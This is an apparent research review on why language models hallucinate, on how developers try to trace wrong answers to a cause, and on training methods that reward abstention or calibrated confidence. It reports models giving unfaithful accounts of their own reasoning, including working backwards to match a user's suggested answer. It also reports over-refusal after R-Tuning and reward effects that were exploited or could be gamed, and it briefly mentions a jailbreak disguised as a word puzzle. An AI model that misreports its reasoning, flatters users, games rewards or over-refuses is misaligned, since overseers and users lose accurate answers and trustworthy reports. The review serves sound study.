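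To test causation, Gao and colleagues multiplied the activity of the H-Neurons by factors from 0 to 3. Amplifying them generally made models more likely to accept a false premise (such as cats having feathers), follow misleading text, drop a correct answer when a user objected, and comply with harmful requests. The increase wasn't steady, and some models complied less at intermediate strengths. Gao and colleagues conclude that H-Neurons promote "over-compliance", a tendency to give users what they ask for at the expense of truth or safety, and that hallucination is one result. But the tests measured compliance, so they don't show that switching off H-Neurons would make ordinary factual answers more accurate.

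Two later studies tested this more directly. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (Vaddi and Vaddi, 2026) repeated the search in five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using six kinds of task. Classifiers had an average AUROC of 0.783 on the task they were trained for and 0.563 on the others, not much better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. In one model, a classifier trained on computer code scored 0.210 on moral questions, far worse than guessing.

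Vaddi and Vaddi's conclusion that different subjects involve different hallucination neurons may be too strong. Their tasks included judging the sentiment of financial news and finding security flaws in code, where an error is a wrong classification rather than an invented fact. The tasks also required different forms of answer, which could change which neurons were active even if the subject stayed the same.

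Their intervention is more informative. In three of the models, switching off the H-Neurons changed the error rate by a statistically insignificant 0.19 percentage points, and tripling their activity had a similarly small effect.

Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, tried to replicate the result in Gemma 3 4B and its medical version, MedGemma 4B. The neurons again predicted false answers, with AUROCs in Gemma from 0.628 on open web questions to 0.974 on biomedical ones. Classifiers trained on one of the three question sets also worked to some extent on the other two. This is compatible with the transfer failures Vaddi and Vaddi found, because all three sets ask for short facts.

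The neurons were largely interchangeable. Of the 22 H-Neurons in Gemma, 19 were strongly correlated in activity (above 0.7) with at least one neuron outside the selected set. When many neurons carry nearly the same information, a method that keeps as few as possible picks somewhat arbitrarily among them. Retraining on resampled data therefore selected different sets, and no neuron appeared in the sets for all three kinds of question.

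Switching off the selected H-Neurons reduced Gemma's accuracy from 49.6% to 47.2% and MedGemma's from 48.6% to 47.7%. Cavus and colleagues say these small but statistically significant drops confirm that the neurons have a causal effect. But switching off neurons that cause hallucination would ideally lead to fewer wrong answers, not lower accuracy. Switching off random neurons from the same layers also lowered Gemma's accuracy, to 48.2%, so much of its drop may not be specific to the H-Neurons. The grading also counted refusals as wrong, so we can't tell from these figures whether false answers became rarer.

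### A late and weak push towards abstaining

Other researchers have looked at how a model chooses between answering and declining. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on questions that either had an answer or could not be answered from the available information. Before the model wrote anything, they compared its raw scores for possible first tokens:

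Δ = highest score of a token that starts an answer − highest score of a token that starts an abstention

A positive Δ means the model favours answering. For one unanswerable question, Qwen 3.5 4B had a Δ of 3.25, so at temperature 1 the leading answer token was about 26 times as probable as the leading abstention token (e^3.25 ≈ 26). The sign of Δ matched what the models then did in 97.6% of cases.

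Δ distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.811, so the models contained information about whether a question was answerable before they began to write. But Δ favoured answering 27% of the unanswerable questions.

Each attention head and block of neurons adds to or subtracts from Δ. To find the important ones, the researchers attached an adjustable gate to each, from 0 (off) to 1 (fully on). They tuned all the gates together to raise Δ on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. In some runs they also pushed every gate to close, and in others they pushed every gate to open. They called components that stayed on despite the push to close "commitment-promoting", and those that stayed off despite the push to open "abstention-promoting". A median of 5.2% of components fell into one of these groups, which together form the commit-abstain circuit.

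The components that promoted committing to an answer tended to be in earlier layers. Even on unanswerable questions that a model eventually declined, the running total favoured answering until about 80% of the way through the layers, then swung sharply towards abstaining. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that models often answer because the push towards abstaining comes late and is too weak.

Their interventions partly support this. Amplifying the abstention-promoting components up to threefold reduced wrongly answered questions by about a third, but wrongly declined questions rose from 32.0% to 41.5%. Even amplifying these components a thousandfold didn't eliminate unsupported answers. By contrast, amplifying the commitment-promoting components tenfold almost eliminated wrongly declined questions.

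Switching off the commitment-promoting components changed 31.7% of decisions from abstaining to answering and only 3.4% the other way, a less expected result. This is probably because the gating method keeps a component on if it raises Δ more for answerable questions than for unanswerable ones. Such a component also helps the model distinguish the two, so removing it makes the model worse at deciding when to decline.

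The study covers only unanswerable questions, so it doesn't explain why a model gives a wrong answer to an answerable one. In tests by Hu and colleagues, for example, models had the separate facts but picked the wrong scientist.

### Controlling the first words of a refusal

Kazei's study suggests that a model's first words can be a misleading measure after an intervention. The study tested three small models, Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, on 784 questions. To check that its probes of the models' internal activity detected more than the wording of the question, Kazei compared them with classifiers that had only the question's text and category. On questions that a model either declined or got wrong, the probe's predictions of which it would do were more accurate than those of the best classifier, by 7.4 percentage points for Qwen and 16.3 for Gemma. Llama's advantage of 2.2 points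 was too small to distinguish from noise.

Kazei then strengthened the pattern associated with refusal. With a push nearly as large as Qwen's normal activations, 97% of 30 previously false answers began with refusal wording such as "As of my knowledge cutoff", but only 30% were refusals, and the rest went on to give an answer. Making the model start with those words, without changing its activations, led to refusals about as often. A strong push in the opposite direction turned 77% of 30 refusals into false answers.

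The model's knowledge seemed largely separate from this pattern. With the strongest push towards refusal, all 30 previously correct answers began with refusal wording, but 53% still ended with the right fact. Steering along the pattern associated with correct answers didn't reliably correct wrong answers, which is similar to what Roy and colleagues found.

This is a reason to be cautious about the other interventions. Ferrando and colleagues counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, so they could have counted replies that began with a refusal and then answered as refusals. Nguyen and colleagues judged the effect of amplification from Δ, which depends on the first token. Δ closely matches behaviour in ordinary answers, but it may not do so after an intervention alters the activations. However, Kazei's own sample was small. Qwen3-1.7B graded the answers, though checks with other models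 broadly agreed with its grades.

Searches of Qwen's dictionary found features for refusal but none for confabulation. False answers seemed to come from the ordinary answering process when a fact was missing. Qwen declined only questions about events after its training data ended, and it answered many others incorrectly. Kazei therefore argues that Qwen answers by default and declines only as an exception, the reverse of the accounts of Claude and Gemma. Llama 3.2 3B looked more like those models, declining 97.5% of the questions about recent events that it failed to answer correctly. The difference probably comes from post-training.

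### How far the findings carry over

The studies agree that a model's internal activity indicates whether it is likely to answer or decline before it writes the first word, and that changing some of this activity can change the response. They also suggest that much of the mechanism behind this forms during pretraining. None of the interventions reliably gets a model to state a fact it had been getting wrong.

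The details generalize less well across models and tasks. Claude and Qwen3-1.7B appear to have opposite defaults. H-Neurons predict errors across several sets of factual questions but not across very different tasks, and attempts to reduce factual errors by switching off these neurons have failed. Developers' findings from one model or task may therefore not apply well to another.

Most of the causal tests used open models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues tested models with up to 70 billion, and Nguyen and colleagues found similar circuits in models with 27 and 35 billion. Anthropic has not published the size of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model from 2024. Steering had weaker effects in the larger models that Ferrando and colleagues tested, and amplifying H-Neurons had less effect on average in larger models. The leading models of late 2026 may work in similar ways,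 but these experiments can't establish that.

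## Why can developers seldom trace a wrong answer to its cause?

When ordinary software gives a wrong result, engineers can usually find and fix the cause, a process called root-cause analysis. If a library catalogue shows the wrong title for a dissertation, for example, an engineer repeats the search, finds the mistyped record or the line of code that reads the wrong column, corrects it, and tests the catalogue again to confirm that the error is gone and nothing else has broken. A wrong title from a language model is much harder to diagnose, even for the company that built the model.

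### One invented title, step by step

In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three assistants, none of which searched the web, for the title of Kalai's dissertation. ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" and dated it 2002. DeepSeek and Llama 4 Scout gave two other titles, dated 2005 and 2007. All three titles and years were wrong; the dissertation dates from 2001.

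Suppose OpenAI's engineers had tried to find the cause of ChatGPT's answer. To reproduce it, they would have needed the same version of the model, the same prompt (including any hidden instructions), the same settings and the same random seed. Even then, other requests processed in the same batch could have changed the text. With enough control over the servers, they could probably have reproduced the answer. But if the model gives a different false title when asked again, the particular title hardly matters. The engineers would instead need to explain why the model keeps giving false titles, and they would measure the failure as a rate, such as the number of false titles per hundred questions.

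Developers usually can't locate the fault because the model, unlike the catalogue, has no record for each dissertation that they can inspect.

Engineers can sometimes correct a wrong answer, such as a false dissertation title, without finding its cause, by training the model on the right title. The model remains about as likely to give a false title for another scholar's dissertation. Such training can also do harm. Gekhman and colleagues found that long fine-tuning on new facts made a model worse at questions it had previously answered correctly.

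Confirming the repair is difficult too. The engineers would have to check that the model gives the right title across many draws and rewordings, and that its other answers have not become worse. In the catalogue, they can list the parts of the program that use a changed line of code, but a change to a model's parameters may affect any answer, so they can only test a sample.

### No line of code holds the fact

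An ordinary program does something because a person programmed it to. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, contrasts this with language models, whose developers set the conditions for learning but do not design what the model learns. He writes that when a usually accurate model makes a mistake, nobody knows precisely why. The code that people wrote, which multiplies the parameters and picks the tokens, may have worked correctly even when the answer is wrong.

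Developers can read every parameter, but a single parameter or neuron rarely has only one function, and even features can serve several purposes. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues found a feature that was active when the model added a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. The same feature was active in cost tables, astronomical timings and academic references. For example, the model used it to date volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* to 1995, by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the first volume. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. An engineer who altered the feature to correct an addition error could therefore make a citation wrong.

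Mapping the features behind an answer also takes a lot of work. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a person needed a few hours to understand the circuits for a prompt of tens of words, and the method captured only a fraction of the model's computation. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that it gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of prompts. Those prompts covered many behaviours and were not a random sample of errors, so the figure does not measure how often the method can diagnose a false answer.

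The method has particular trouble explaining why something did not happen. When a user disguised a request for dangerous instructions as a word puzzle, Claude 3.5 Haiku began to comply, and the map didn't show why the circuit for refusing had not activated. Lindsey and colleagues call this a general shortcoming. It matters for tracing false answers because a model that hallucinates has often also failed to decline the question.

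Their best-explained false answer, in which the model wrongly credited a famous paper to Andrej Karpathy, illustrates how far a diagnosis can go. The experiments are good evidence about which features led the model to answer, but they don't show what in training made those features respond to Karpathy's name. They also don't show how to retrain the model so that it declines in such cases but still answers when it has the fact.

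### Tracing an answer to training documents

Another approach is to look for the documents from which the model learned its answer. The most direct test would be to remove one document, train the model again and compare the results, but nobody could afford to do this for billions of documents. Influence functions estimate the outcome without retraining. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) uses them to study how models learn grammar. Let f be the quantity to explain, such as the log-probability of the false title, and let N be the number of training documents. Removing document i changes f by approximately

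(1/N) × qᵀ H⁻¹ gᵢ

Here gᵢ is the gradient of the training loss on document i, the direction of parameter change that increases that loss fastest. Likewise, q is the gradient of f. The Hessian, H, describes how the average loss curves around the trained parameters. A strongly negative result means that the false title would have been less probable without the document.

The formula needs the inverse of H, which is hard to compute because H has an entry for every pair of parameters. For a model with 70 billion parameters, that is about 5 × 10²¹ entries, so researchers use approximations. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes several that compress each document's gradient, including LoRIF (2026), which works on models of that size. The compressed form used in that paper stores 64 numbers per layer, compared with 1,024 in an earlier form.

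*Influcoder* (2026) notes that influence methods still require more computation as the number of documents and answers to explain grows, because they need a gradient for each one. The paper also reports that these methods consistently outperform simpler ones at matching factual claims to the training examples that support them. So they may help a developer find the source of a false statement that the model learned from a particular document.

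A method that needs less computation searches the training data for the wording of the answer. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) publishes its OLMo models with their training data, and *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for searching that data. For one model, OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, the tool covers 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. Ai2 has sorted the text in advance, so the tool can find any phrase quickly, as a reader finds a word in a dictionary. It finds the longest passages of an answer that appear word for word in the data and keeps the least probable ones, judged by how often their individual words occur. These tend to be long or to contain rare words. The tool then displays up to ten matching documents for each passage. A typical answer of 458 tokens yields about 23 passages before overlapping ones are merged, and the search takes 4.5 seconds on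 average.

Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn users not to treat the documents OLMoTrace retrieves as causes of the answer or as evidence for it. A document may share a phrase with the answer but have had little effect on the model, and the model may express what it learned from a document in other words. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that OLMoTrace did much worse than a competing method on code passages longer than 15 tokens when the variables had been renamed, because each new name interrupted the match.

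Both kinds of tracing work poorly on an invented dissertation title. If the model made the title up, probably no document contains it. A word search might find "Topics in Machine Learning" in many places, while an influence estimate might divide responsibility among thousands of theses, papers and web pages that made such a title plausible. The more important cause could be that the true title was missing from the training data or appeared only once. Influence functions score documents that are present, so they can't identify a missing one. For most commercial models, only the developer could try either method, because the training data is private.

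### The model's own explanation

The easiest way to investigate an answer is to ask the model how it reached it, but the reply may not describe the actual computation. Lindsey and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Haiku add 36 and 59. Inside the model, one group of features estimated the sum at about 92 while another determined that its last digit was 5, and together they produced 95. When asked how it got 95, the model wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens.

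That is the method people learn at school, and the researchers found no sign that the model had used it. They think the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to calculate through a separate process that never required it to describe its steps. An explanation of an invented title could be wrong for the same reason. If the model writes that it confused two scholars, it may be imitating what people write after such a mistake.

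Reasoning that a model writes before its answer can be misleading too. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a problem that required five times the cosine of 23,423, which it couldn't calculate directly, and told it that a user had got 4. The model worked backwards from the user's answer. Since 4 divided by 5 is 0.8, it wrote that the cosine was 0.8 and then multiplied by 5 to get 4. When the researchers suggested other answers, the written steps consistently led to those answers. On an easier problem involving the square root of 0.64, the written steps matched how the model computed the answer. A reader therefore can't tell from the text alone whether written reasoning is accurate.

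A later test of reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps, put hints in the questions and checked whether the models mentioned using them. According to Longterm Wiki, a secondary source, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25% of the time. A developer who checked only for such a mention would therefore have missed the hint's influence in most cases. The figure may be quite different for current models in ordinary use, because the test used planted hints and models from early 2025.

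### Causes of many errors and causes of one

Researchers can often explain why a kind of error is common without being able to explain any one instance of it. The singleton rate, for example, gives a rough minimum for how often a calibrated base model will invent birthdays. Researchers can't use it to predict which birthdays a particular model will get wrong, or to show that a given wrong date came from a gap in the training data.

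The wrong dissertation title has at least three possible explanations. The correct title may have been too rare in the training data for the model to learn it. The model may have stored the title but failed to retrieve it, as Hu and colleagues observed with facts about scientists. Post-training may also have rewarded giving an answer over admitting ignorance. Several of these could be true at once, and changing any one of them might have prevented the error, in which case it has no single root cause.

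A developer can narrow the possibilities by asking the model to pick the true title from a list of plausible ones. If it reliably picks correctly, it has probably stored some information about the title, and the problem is more likely to be retrieval. If it does no better than chance, it more likely lacks the knowledge. Tests like these can suggest whether to add data or change the training, but they don't identify the fault inside the model.

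### Three faults that Anthropic traced

Some causes lie outside the model, and developers can trace these much as they would in other software. In August 2025, users began to complain that Claude's answers had gotten worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, attributes the decline to three faults in the systems that run the model.

| Fault | What went wrong | Known effects | Correction |
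|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error, from 5 August | Some short requests went to servers set up for very long texts | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, and 16% in the worst hour | Anthropic corrected the routing from 4 September |
| Output corruption, from 25 August | A wrong setting sometimes made unsuitable tokens very probable, such as Thai characters in an English answer | Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September |
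| Token-selection bug, from late August | Software sometimes dropped the most probable token | Confirmed in Haiku 3.5 and suspected in Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | Anthropic reversed the change and later adopted a more exact method |

The token-selection bug shows how difficult even this kind of tracing can be. In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers noticed that the most probable token sometimes disappeared when the temperature was zero. Two parts of the calculation used different levels of precision and could identify different tokens as the most probable, so the engineers added a workaround. In August 2025, they fixed the precision problem and removed the workaround, which had been hiding a deeper bug. A fast, approximate method of finding the most probable tokens sometimes gave completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations.

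Whether the bug appeared depended on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on. The engineers eventually wrote a short program that reproduced it and found that the same code gave correct results on an ordinary processor. They never reproduced the bug on Sonnet 4 and reversed the change there only as a precaution, so for that model they took the third step of root-cause analysis without completing the first.

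Anthropic's tests had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The tests were also noisy. A fault that affects 0.8% of requests can lower a test score by at most 0.8 percentage points, which is easy to mistake for random variation. Different faults also produced different symptoms on different platforms, so users' reports did not point to one cause. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. Anthropic responded by developing more sensitive tests and planning to run them continuously on the systems that serve users.

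The engineers succeeded because the faults were in code and settings that people had recently changed. They could compare answers from before and after a change, then undo it, without explaining anything about the model's parameters.

Even so, they explained a decline in quality but not each bad answer. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10% of answers from healthy servers are wrong and 15% from faulty ones. If the fault never turns a wrong answer into a right one, it causes a third of the wrong answers from the faulty servers. A user who received one of those wrong answers could not tell whether the fault caused it.

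### An increase that OpenAI could not explain

OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini (April 2025) reported a decline that had no such explanation. On PersonQA, a set of questions about people, o3 hallucinated about twice as often as the older o1. The table gives the published percentages, and the last row is what remains after subtracting them from 100.

| PersonQA result | o1 | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
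| Correct | 47% | 59% | 36% |
| Hallucinated | 16% | 33% | 48% |
| Remainder, presumably mostly abstentions | 37% | 8% | 16% |

OpenAI had expected o4-mini to do worse because smaller models know less about the world. It observed that o3 made more claims overall, and therefore more correct claims as well as more false ones. The table supports this. Out of every 100 questions, o3 answered 29 more than o1, giving 12 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones. But a larger share of o3's answers were wrong, about 36% compared with 25% for o1.

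Something in the training must have made o3 more willing to answer, but saying that it "makes more claims" doesn't explain what that was. OpenAI said that more research was needed to understand the cause. An explanation would also have to account for why the hallucination rate rose much less on SimpleQA, from 44% to 51%, than on the other test.

On these figures, training models to reason at length does not simply make them hallucinate more. The o1 model also reasons at length, but its rate was slightly lower than the 19% Techzine reported for GPT-4.5, which does not.

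The incentives described by Kalai and colleagues fit the results better. Under ordinary accuracy scoring, o3 scores 59 and o1 scores 47. If each error lost a point, o1 would lead by 31 to 26. A developer choosing between training methods by accuracy would have preferred o3's. But OpenAI presumably developed o1 under similar pressures, so incentives alone can't explain why the newer model hallucinated more. The paper by Kalai and colleagues, published five months after the system card, explains hallucination in general and doesn't diagnose this increase.

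Outsiders could do little to investigate. Simon Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, noted that PersonQA was an internal test and that OpenAI did not appear to have shared further details. He also doubted that one such result justified the many headlines. That doubt was reasonable, but a doubling on a company's own test still deserved an explanation. OpenAI has since retired both models.

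### Could interpretability make diagnosis routine?

Amodei expects interpretability, the study of what happens inside models, to change this. He wrote in 2025 that he would bet strongly on a reliable "MRI for AI" within five to ten years, and that Anthropic aimed to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. As early evidence, he described an exercise in which one team planted a flaw in a model and several others tried to find it. More than one team succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools.

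The flaw in that exercise was deliberate and affected the model's behaviour in general. Finding such a flaw is probably easier than explaining why a model got one fact wrong, and a tool could meet Anthropic's 2027 goal without being able to explain single errors. Amodei also acknowledged that much remained to be mapped. Researchers had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but he thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts.

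By late 2026, researchers were combining methods, analysing a model's internals to suggest where a behaviour came from and then searching the training data to check. But in a November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues call the assumption that understanding a model's mechanisms makes it safer "largely untested". They also say researchers are divided over the field's aims. Some are building tools for steering and monitoring models that don't require a full explanation, while others are still working towards a complete causal account.

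In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott think it unlikely that anyone could reduce a leading model's behaviour to a paragraph that a person can understand, because its parameters take up terabytes. They compare a model to the weather, which meteorologists do not predict by following every molecule. A short explanation would also have to leave out unusual cases, where failures often occur.

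This argument is stronger against explaining a whole model than against explaining one answer. One sentence can describe the path from Dallas to Texas to Austin, but not the whole model that computes it. But the prompts for which researchers can explain the answer this briefly may be the easier ones, and a false answer is more likely to be one of the unusual cases.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to disappointing results in the field. Google DeepMind researchers needed months to find a group of neurons involved in one task in a 70-billion-parameter model, and those neurons performed worse when the task's format changed slightly. In March 2025, DeepMind gave lower priority to sparse autoencoders, which had done worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent. The 2026 studies of H-Neurons also support the sceptics, because switching those neurons off did not reduce factual errors.

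Some researchers prefer to study and adjust patterns of activity across many neurons, without first explaining each component. They report that this has made models more honest and more resistant to attack. The method has shown little promise so far for correcting facts. In their 2026 experiments, Roy and colleagues corrected none of the wrong answers by steering along such a pattern, though they tried it at only one layer.

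Developers can also judge a model by its behaviour alone, without an internal explanation. Barez and colleagues describe this as the default way to assess models, but they object that two models can give identical answers on a test while using different computations, one of which may be a shortcut that fails on other questions. Behavioural results also don't show which components to change to remove one piece of knowledge and leave the rest alone.

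A case from 2026 shows how much developers can learn from a model's behaviour when they also have its training records. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" appeared in ChatGPT's answers 175% more often than before. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains how the company's researchers found the cause. The "Nerdy" personality, an optional style, produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, about 78 times the rate per response of the other styles combined. The researchers then compared training outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same tasks that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the outputs that mentioned the creatures higher.

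Training applied this reward only with the Nerdy instructions, but the habit spread to answers without them. OpenAI thinks later training on the model's own outputs may have reinforced it. The company removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training and still had the habit. OpenAI therefore had to add an instruction in Codex, its coding tool, for the model not to mention goblins.

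OpenAI describes this as finding the root cause, and its account includes no analysis of features or circuits. The investigation was easier than most because researchers could search for one unusual word and count it automatically. Invented dissertation titles share no such word, so someone has to check whether each title is correct before anyone can look for a pattern in the training.

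## How does training reduce false and inconsistent answers, and at what cost?

OpenAI's researchers traced the goblins to a reward. Developers usually can't trace false answers to a cause, so they measure how often a model makes a certain kind of error, create training examples or a reward that discourages it, train the model further, and measure again.

### Training without a diagnosis

Reinforcement learning can reduce false and inconsistent answers even when nobody knows the mechanism that produces them. The model writes several answers to a question, a grader scores them, and the training software changes the parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable. To calculate the change, the software needs only the scores and the gradient of each answer's log-probability, which it can compute for all the parameters at once, so nobody has to work out which parameters hold a fact or produce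 a confident guess.

For this training to work, the model must already produce the desired response at least occasionally, because training can't reward a response that never appears. Its internal activity must also differ between questions it will get right and questions it will get wrong. Otherwise, training can make it abstain more often, but not specifically on the questions it would get wrong. Probes and the commit-abstain circuit suggest that such differences exist, though they are far from perfect guides. Training can strengthen the connection between such a signal and "I don't know" even if researchers have found neither the signal nor the connection.

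The drawback is that nobody knows what else the update has changed, so the second measurement has to cover subjects that the training did not. Several of the methods below look much worse on those subjects.

### Abstaining on questions the model fails

*R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and Lin, 2023) proposed an early method for teaching a model to decline questions. The developer first finds training questions that the model can't answer correctly, then trains it to answer those questions with "I don't know".

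In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) later built their own version for comparison. They drew 256 answers to each training question at temperature 0.6 and, if none was right, replaced the correct answer in the training data with "I don't know". So a model that failed to expand PGGB in all 256 attempts would learn to decline the question, but a single lucky success would keep the correct expansion in the data.

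This sharply reduced wrong answers, but it also reduced right ones. Across four tests of factual knowledge, without retrieved documents, the small model Qwen2.5-7B's share of wrong answers fell from 61.4% to 11.3%, while its share of right answers fell by more than half, from 22.7% to 9.8%.

Zhang and colleagues had found that the ability to refuse carried over to other tasks. In the comparison by Wei and colleagues, it carried over too strongly. A model trained this way on factual questions declined 91.3% of the problems in GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, and its share of correct answers fell from 83.0% to 2.4%. The model had learned to decline without learning to tell which problems it could solve. Wei and colleagues were testing a rival to their own method, so a more careful implementation might have done better.

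### Learning from better and worse answers

A developer can also train on pairs of answers, one more accurate than the other. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023) did this with direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. For each pair, the loss is

−log σ(β × (change for the better answer − change for the worse answer))

Each "change" is how much the answer's log-probability has risen since this training began. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the difference between the two changes counts. At the start, both changes are zero and the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. If β is 0.1, the better answer's log-probability has risen by 4 and the worse one's has fallen by 6, the loss is −log σ(1), or about 0.31.

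The loss depends only on the difference between the two changes. It would be the same if the better answer had fallen by 2 and the worse one by 12, but the model would then have become less likely to write either. The lost probability would shift to other answers, and the formula doesn't ensure that those are true.

Someone must also decide which answer in each pair is more accurate, and human raters can't check millions of biographies. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* identifies building suitable pairs as the remaining difficulty. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026) still uses DPO but, as its title indicates, takes its preferences from several imperfect automatic measures. Combining them should help where their mistakes differ, but an error that all of them miss will not count against a summary, however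 often the developer repeats the cycle.

### Rewarding an abstention above an error

Wei and colleagues' own method changes the reward so that a right answer earns +1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1. They compared this with a right-or-wrong reward, which gives −1 to both abstentions and errors.

For each question, the model writes a group of answers, and the software calculates how much better or worse each one did than the rest:

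advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. Suppose a group contains one invented answer and one "I don't know". With the right-or-wrong reward, both earn −1, so both have zero advantage and training favors neither. With the three-way reward, "I don't know" has an advantage of +1 and the invented answer has an advantage of −1.

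Under Wei and colleagues' formula, abstention is penalised only in groups where right answers outnumber wrong ones. They say it is penalised in any group that also contains a right answer, but in a group with one right answer, one abstention and two wrong answers, the advantages are about 1.5, 0.3, −0.9 and −0.9, so the abstention is still reinforced. The reward therefore pushes the model to answer when its attempts are right more often than wrong, which is the 50% threshold that a one-point penalty implies.

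They trained two small models on CRAG, a set of factual questions. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG's test questions, with retrieved documents in the prompt.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Examples of correct answers | 50.7% | 49.3% | 0.0% |
| R-Tuning | 48.4% | 33.1% | 18.5% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
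| Three-way reward | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

The right-or-wrong reward produced the most right answers and almost eliminated abstention, as the incentive account predicts. The three-way reward produced 3.7 percentage points fewer right answers than that, but also 20.1 points fewer wrong ones, which is a very good trade-off for most purposes. The trade-off was less favourable when the prompt contained no documents. Averaged over the four tests, training with the three-way reward then reduced Qwen2.5-7B's wrong answers from 61.4% to 12.9%, but also reduced its right answers from 22.7% to 18.6%.

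How much to reward an abstention depends on how harmful errors are, so a hospital and a quiz app might reasonably train with different rewards. When Wei and colleagues raised the reward from 0 to 0.5, which made answering worthwhile only above 75% confidence, wrong answers fell from 19.4% to 15.8% and right answers from 56.6% to 50.5%. They conclude that a reward of 0 gives the best balance, but they measured the balance with a score that also gives abstentions 0. If the score gives abstentions 0.5 instead, the model trained with 0.5 scores higher, by about 51.6 to 49.2.

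The gains partly carried over to other tests. When Llama answered without documents, its wrong answers fell by almost two thirds on CRAG (44.5% to 16.3%) and by just over a third on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries (49.2% to 30.9%). On GSM8K, where R-Tuning's results collapsed, the three-way reward raised right answers slightly, from 83.0% to 84.6%, and cut wrong ones from 16.3% to 12.7%.

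In one variation, Wei and colleagues gave a full point for abstaining on questions that the model had failed in all 256 attempts before training. With documents in the prompt, this lowered Llama's average score (right answers minus wrong ones) from 25.6 to 23.2. They attribute the drop to the list of failed questions going out of date as the model improves. This helps explain the contrast with R-Tuning, which relies entirely on such a list, whereas the simple reward is based on the model's current answers.

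### Rewarding accurate confidence

An abstention discards information if the model has a fairly good guess. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, instead train a model to give an answer together with a number for its confidence. Their reward uses the Brier score, the squared difference between a forecast and what happened. If c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, the reward is

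c − (q − c)²

A right answer given with 80% confidence earns 1 − 0.04 = 0.96. A wrong answer with the same confidence earns −0.64. Now suppose that the answer has a 60% chance of being right. On average, stating 100% earns 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.20, stating 80% earns 0.32, and stating 60% earns 0.36. In general, if p is the chance of being right, the average reward is

p² − (q − p)²

The second term is smallest when q equals p, so the model is rewarded most when its stated confidence matches its chance of being right. The remaining term, p², grows with p, so the model is also rewarded for choosing the answer most likely to be right. Damani and colleagues prove both properties.

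Not every measure of calibration has the second property. If the Brier term is replaced by the logarithm of the probability given to the outcome, a calibrated answer with a 60% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.6 − 0.67, or about −0.07. An absurd answer given with 0% confidence has a reward of zero. A model trained on that reward could therefore score higher by deliberately giving wrong answers and reporting no confidence in them.

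The experiment used Qwen2.5-7B and 20,000 questions adapted from HotpotQA, each of which requires facts from two paragraphs. Each prompt contained eight paragraphs. Damani and colleagues had removed both of the necessary paragraphs for a third of the questions, one for another third, and neither for the rest, so the model had good reason to be more confident on some questions than on others. To measure calibration error, they sorted the answers into ten groups by stated confidence, compared each group's average confidence with its share of correct answers, and averaged the gaps.

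| Model | HotpotQA: right | HotpotQA: calibration error | Six other tests: right | Six other tests: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Brier reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The model trained on the right-or-wrong reward was right 63% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.37, as it would if it claimed certainty about almost every answer. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.50, so it was no better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. The Brier reward nearly eliminated the calibration error and lowered accuracy by less than a percentage point.

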